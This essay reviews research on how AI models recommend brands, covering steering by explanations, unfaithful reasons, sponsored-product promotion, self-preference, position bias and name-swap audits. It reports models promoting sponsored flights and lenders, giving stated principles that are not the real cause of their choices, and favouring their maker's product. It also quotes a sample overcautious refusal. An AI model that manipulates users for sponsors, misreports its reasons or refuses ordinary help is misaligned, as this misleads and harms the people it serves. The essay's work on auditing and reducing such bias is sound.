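When an assistant names a product without giving a reason, people can assume it has good evidence for recommending that product. A stated reason, such as "it has the longest battery life of the watches under €300", gives them something to check. But it also makes the answer longer, and its wording can steer their choice.

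*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes two randomised studies with 529 people, in which a model's explanations mentioned a verified fact about a product's sustainability. When the explanation stated the fact plainly, people chose sustainable products no more often than chance. Framing the fact around its good consequences, or around what other people do, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice, which would be a rise from 50% to 67% if the chance was even to begin with. People were about equally satisfied with their choices whichever wording they saw, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal the steering.

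The reason a model gives may also not be why it chose the product. A model that recommends Brooks will probably mention cushioning, when it may have picked up a preference for the brand in training. Parikh followed three open models through their training, including a stage that used pairs of answers with one marked as better. During that stage, the models' preference for the commonly picked brands over the commonly named ones grew by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the pairs contained almost no brands. Parikh suspects that the models used to judge the answers passed on their own preferences.

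*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested models' explanations on questions unrelated to products. It found that a model's explanations generally helped other models predict its behaviour, but about 7% of those from leading models and 15% from small ones led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

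### Selection criteria

Stating the criteria behind a recommendation helps readers see whether it applies to them. For example, if an assistant says it chose a watch for runners who don't need maps, a runner who does need them can ignore the recommendation.

Criteria can also change what the model searches for. Monaco and colleagues found that when they described a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, 86% to 96% of answers about fashion, sport and travel involved a web search that mentioned price. Without a description, the figure was 25% to 46%.

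Brand names have less influence on an assistant's rankings when it has comparable facts about the products. In 14,395 trials by Chu and Hou, prices, ratings and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in products' ranks, and brand identity explained 1.2%. Brand mattered most when these facts were middling, where known brands had an average rank of 1.50 out of ten, compared with 5.62 for invented brands with the same specifications. The facts have to be true, though, since invented evidence also swayed the models.

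This takes more effort from the user, who has to describe their needs or answer questions. A company could also choose criteria that its preferred product is sure to meet.

Telling a model to be fair is a weak substitute for giving it criteria. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on recommending stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings products. The Gini index, used to measure how concentrated the recommendations were, averaged 0.93. Four changes to the prompt, including "You are a fair recommender system", lowered it by only 0.02 on average. An instruction to treat each group fairly did best, lowering the index by 0.05 on average, but the index fell by 0.17 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and rose by 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. Newer models may respond better, but a lower index would show only that the recommendations were more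 varied, not that they were better.

### Asking for a comparison table

A single name can suggest that every alternative is worse. If the assistant shows comparable alternatives, the user can judge that for themselves. Maier and colleagues tested this in their repeat of the experiment with the expensive sponsored flight. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and ran 100 trials with each model:

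| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser, not the booking site's | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

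When asked for a table, IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro had the highest rate of any model, at 8%. The average for the open models stayed below 2% whichever of three judge models classified the answers.

Maier and colleagues suggest that price dominates in a neutral table, so an instruction to "favour" a sponsor can have little influence. The model also has to write down both prices before it recommends anything, and its recommendation depends partly on what it has already written. Asking it to act as an independent adviser provides no such facts, and some models apparently treated that request as role-play.

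But the table may not explain most of the improvement, because the same request told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, that rule alone worked almost as well as the rule and table together. The table may have helped with GPT-4o, which recommended the sponsored flight in 13% of trials with the rule alone and in none with both. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask for a table without saying how to choose from it.

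The request takes a few seconds to type, but the user has to know that it helps. The "cheapest acceptable" rule also doesn't suit someone who would pay more for a shorter journey. The researchers gave the models both flights, whereas in ordinary shopping the assistant chooses which products to compare. A comparison of three watches can leave out a better fourth one.

### Why a table may not help with payday loans

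Maier and colleagues tried these requests only on flights. They argue that comparison wouldn't help the users in their payday-loan test, because someone who urgently needs money can't shop around.

The table could also be misleading. The flight test's list already included the customer's better option, but the loan prompt named only the sponsors, so a table might compare two expensive lenders and make the cheaper one look sensible. The table would need to include options such as getting help from a charity or not borrowing at all. A frightened user may not think to ask about those, so the assistant has to raise them.

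Maier and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only control left for such cases. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders in the original experiment, which suggests that a model can avoid promoting them without a special request from the user.

### Generic names and changes of order

An assistant can use a generic name to say what to buy without suggesting that a particular maker is better. This works well for many medicines. "Ibuprofen" covers Advil and cheaper equivalents with the same active ingredient, so the buyer loses little by not having a brand name. A description such as "a GPS watch with 20 hours of battery life" is less helpful, because the buyer still has to find one, probably through a search engine or shop that sells advertising.

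The evidence for using generic names is indirect. In the browsing study by Iannelli and Ai, searches rose much more for recommended brands than for similar brands the answer left out. Leaving out the name should therefore send fewer people to one company, but the study doesn't show whether they would buy something better.

Changing the order of names is meant to stop readers from assuming the first is best. It would probably achieve little in a finished answer, since order made almost no difference in the same browsing study. It would also hide a real ranking if the assistant had good reasons for one.

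Varying the order of the options that the model reads makes more sense. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found that this order can strongly affect what a model recommends. In Chu and Hou's trials, position explained 6.5% of the variation in rank, about five times as much as brand. Bito and colleagues reduced this effect by having the model build its ranking through repeated selection. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) lists other remedies, including combining several results and training models to ignore order. Running a model several times costs more and can keep the user waiting.

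### Commercial ties

Disclosing a commercial tie warns the reader that the advice may be biased. A short label may not be enough. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, the "Sponsored" labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. A fuller disclosure would explain what the sponsor paid for and what the company told the assistant to do.

An assistant should also disclose who made it when that matters. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Chrome and Google's search engine less often than other companies' models did, so models don't always favour their maker's products. However, disclosure will lead some readers to reject good advice.

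### One question, three answers

Suppose the owner of six gyms asks which database to use for a new booking website. The assistant could give just a name:

> PostgreSQL.

This is a reasonable choice, but the owner can't tell why it suits a booking website or whether the assistant considered anything else. An overcautious assistant might refuse to choose:

> There are many databases, and each has strengths and weaknesses. I can't recommend a particular product. Please consult a qualified professional.

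That answer endorses nothing, but the owner is no closer to a decision. A reasoned recommendation would name a product and explain the choice:

> I'd use PostgreSQL. Lots of customers may book at once, and it can handle that without selling the same place twice. It's free, but somebody has to run the server, or you'll have to pay for hosting. MySQL would also work, and makes sense if your developer knows it better. SQLite is simpler because it keeps everything in one file, but it handles only one change at a time, which could slow things down when bookings open. I'm answering from memory and haven't compared current hosting prices.

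This version mentions a drawback of the recommended product and an advantage of each alternative. That matters because people in the book experiment were more likely to choose sponsored books when the assistant gave caveats only for the other books.

The last sentence is useful because people may assume that an assistant with web search has used it. Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 the 42 recommendation questions with web search available, and it never searched. The longer answer takes about half a minute to read, but an owner in a hurry can stop after the first sentence.

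### Should assistants name brands at all?

One argument against naming brands is that a popular assistant can advise millions of people, while a human adviser who is too fond of Apple shares affects a few dozen clients. In Zhi and colleagues' test, Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of the money it allocated to stocks into Apple. If many people followed such advice, it could inflate share prices and make it harder for smaller companies to raise money. An assistant that only explained what to look for would avoid pushing everyone towards the same few companies.

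But refusing to name brands withholds help from the people who need it most. An experienced programmer already knows PostgreSQL, while the owner of the gyms may not. The owner would have to look elsewhere and might find an advertisement instead.

Giving every brand equal exposure can promote worse products. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications than a known one, the models in Chu and Hou's study chose the better product about 97% of the time. Splitting recommendations equally between the two brands would have sent half of the buyers to the worse product.

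Equal exposure makes more sense when the products are equally good. Chu and Hou's ten products had identical specifications, so rotating the recommendation would have given newcomers a chance and apparently done buyers little harm. If the established company has better quality control, the assistant can cite its longer record as the reason for recommending it, and the buyer can decide whether that record matters.

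On balance, assistants should name brands when they can give a relevant reason for the choice. When they can't tell which of two products is better, they should say so and name both.

### Swapping names to check an assistant

Monaco and colleagues' experiment provides a practical way to check whether a model treats equal products equally. They suggest that companies could run such an audit cheaply before releasing a model:

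1. Collect real product pages for a question such as "Which running shoes should I buy?"
2. On one page, replace the brand, product name, product codes and web address with placeholders.
3. Fill the placeholders with the real names, a competitor's names or invented ones, and leave every other word the same.
4. Have the model rank the pages many times, with each page appearing equally often in each position.
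5. Compare the page's average rank under the different names.

If the rank changes consistently, the name caused the change. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) applies the same idea to advertising by replacing the advertiser in pairs of search queries and advertisements.

The audit can't show whether the name's effect is justified. A model might rank a brand higher because it is famous or because its products last longer, and both would produce the same result. The rest of the page can also reveal the brand. When Monaco and colleagues removed all the names and asked the models whose page it was, the models guessed correctly 38% of the time. That didn't appear to affect the results, but it could be a bigger problem for a distinctive product.

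An audit that supplies the pages also can't detect brands the model would never have suggested. Malthouse and colleagues therefore recommend using outside sources to list competitors before asking the model anything. With their own list, they found that six models never suggested Philips coffee makers or Virgin Voyages cruises in reply to a simple request.

A ranking also leaves out how the assistant describes the products, so an auditor would have to compare the descriptions as well.

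Finally, the public version of an assistant may behave differently from the model in the audit. Monaco and colleagues used developer interfaces with web search off. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same shopping questions to ChatGPT's public and developer versions moments apart, the sources displayed by the two versions had on average only 12.0% of their websites in common, compared with 14.8% for Gemini. An audit through a developer interface would also miss an instruction to favour sponsors that a company had added only to its public assistant.

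Outside researchers may soon be able to check more of this in the EU. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI will therefore have to share internal data with approved researchers.
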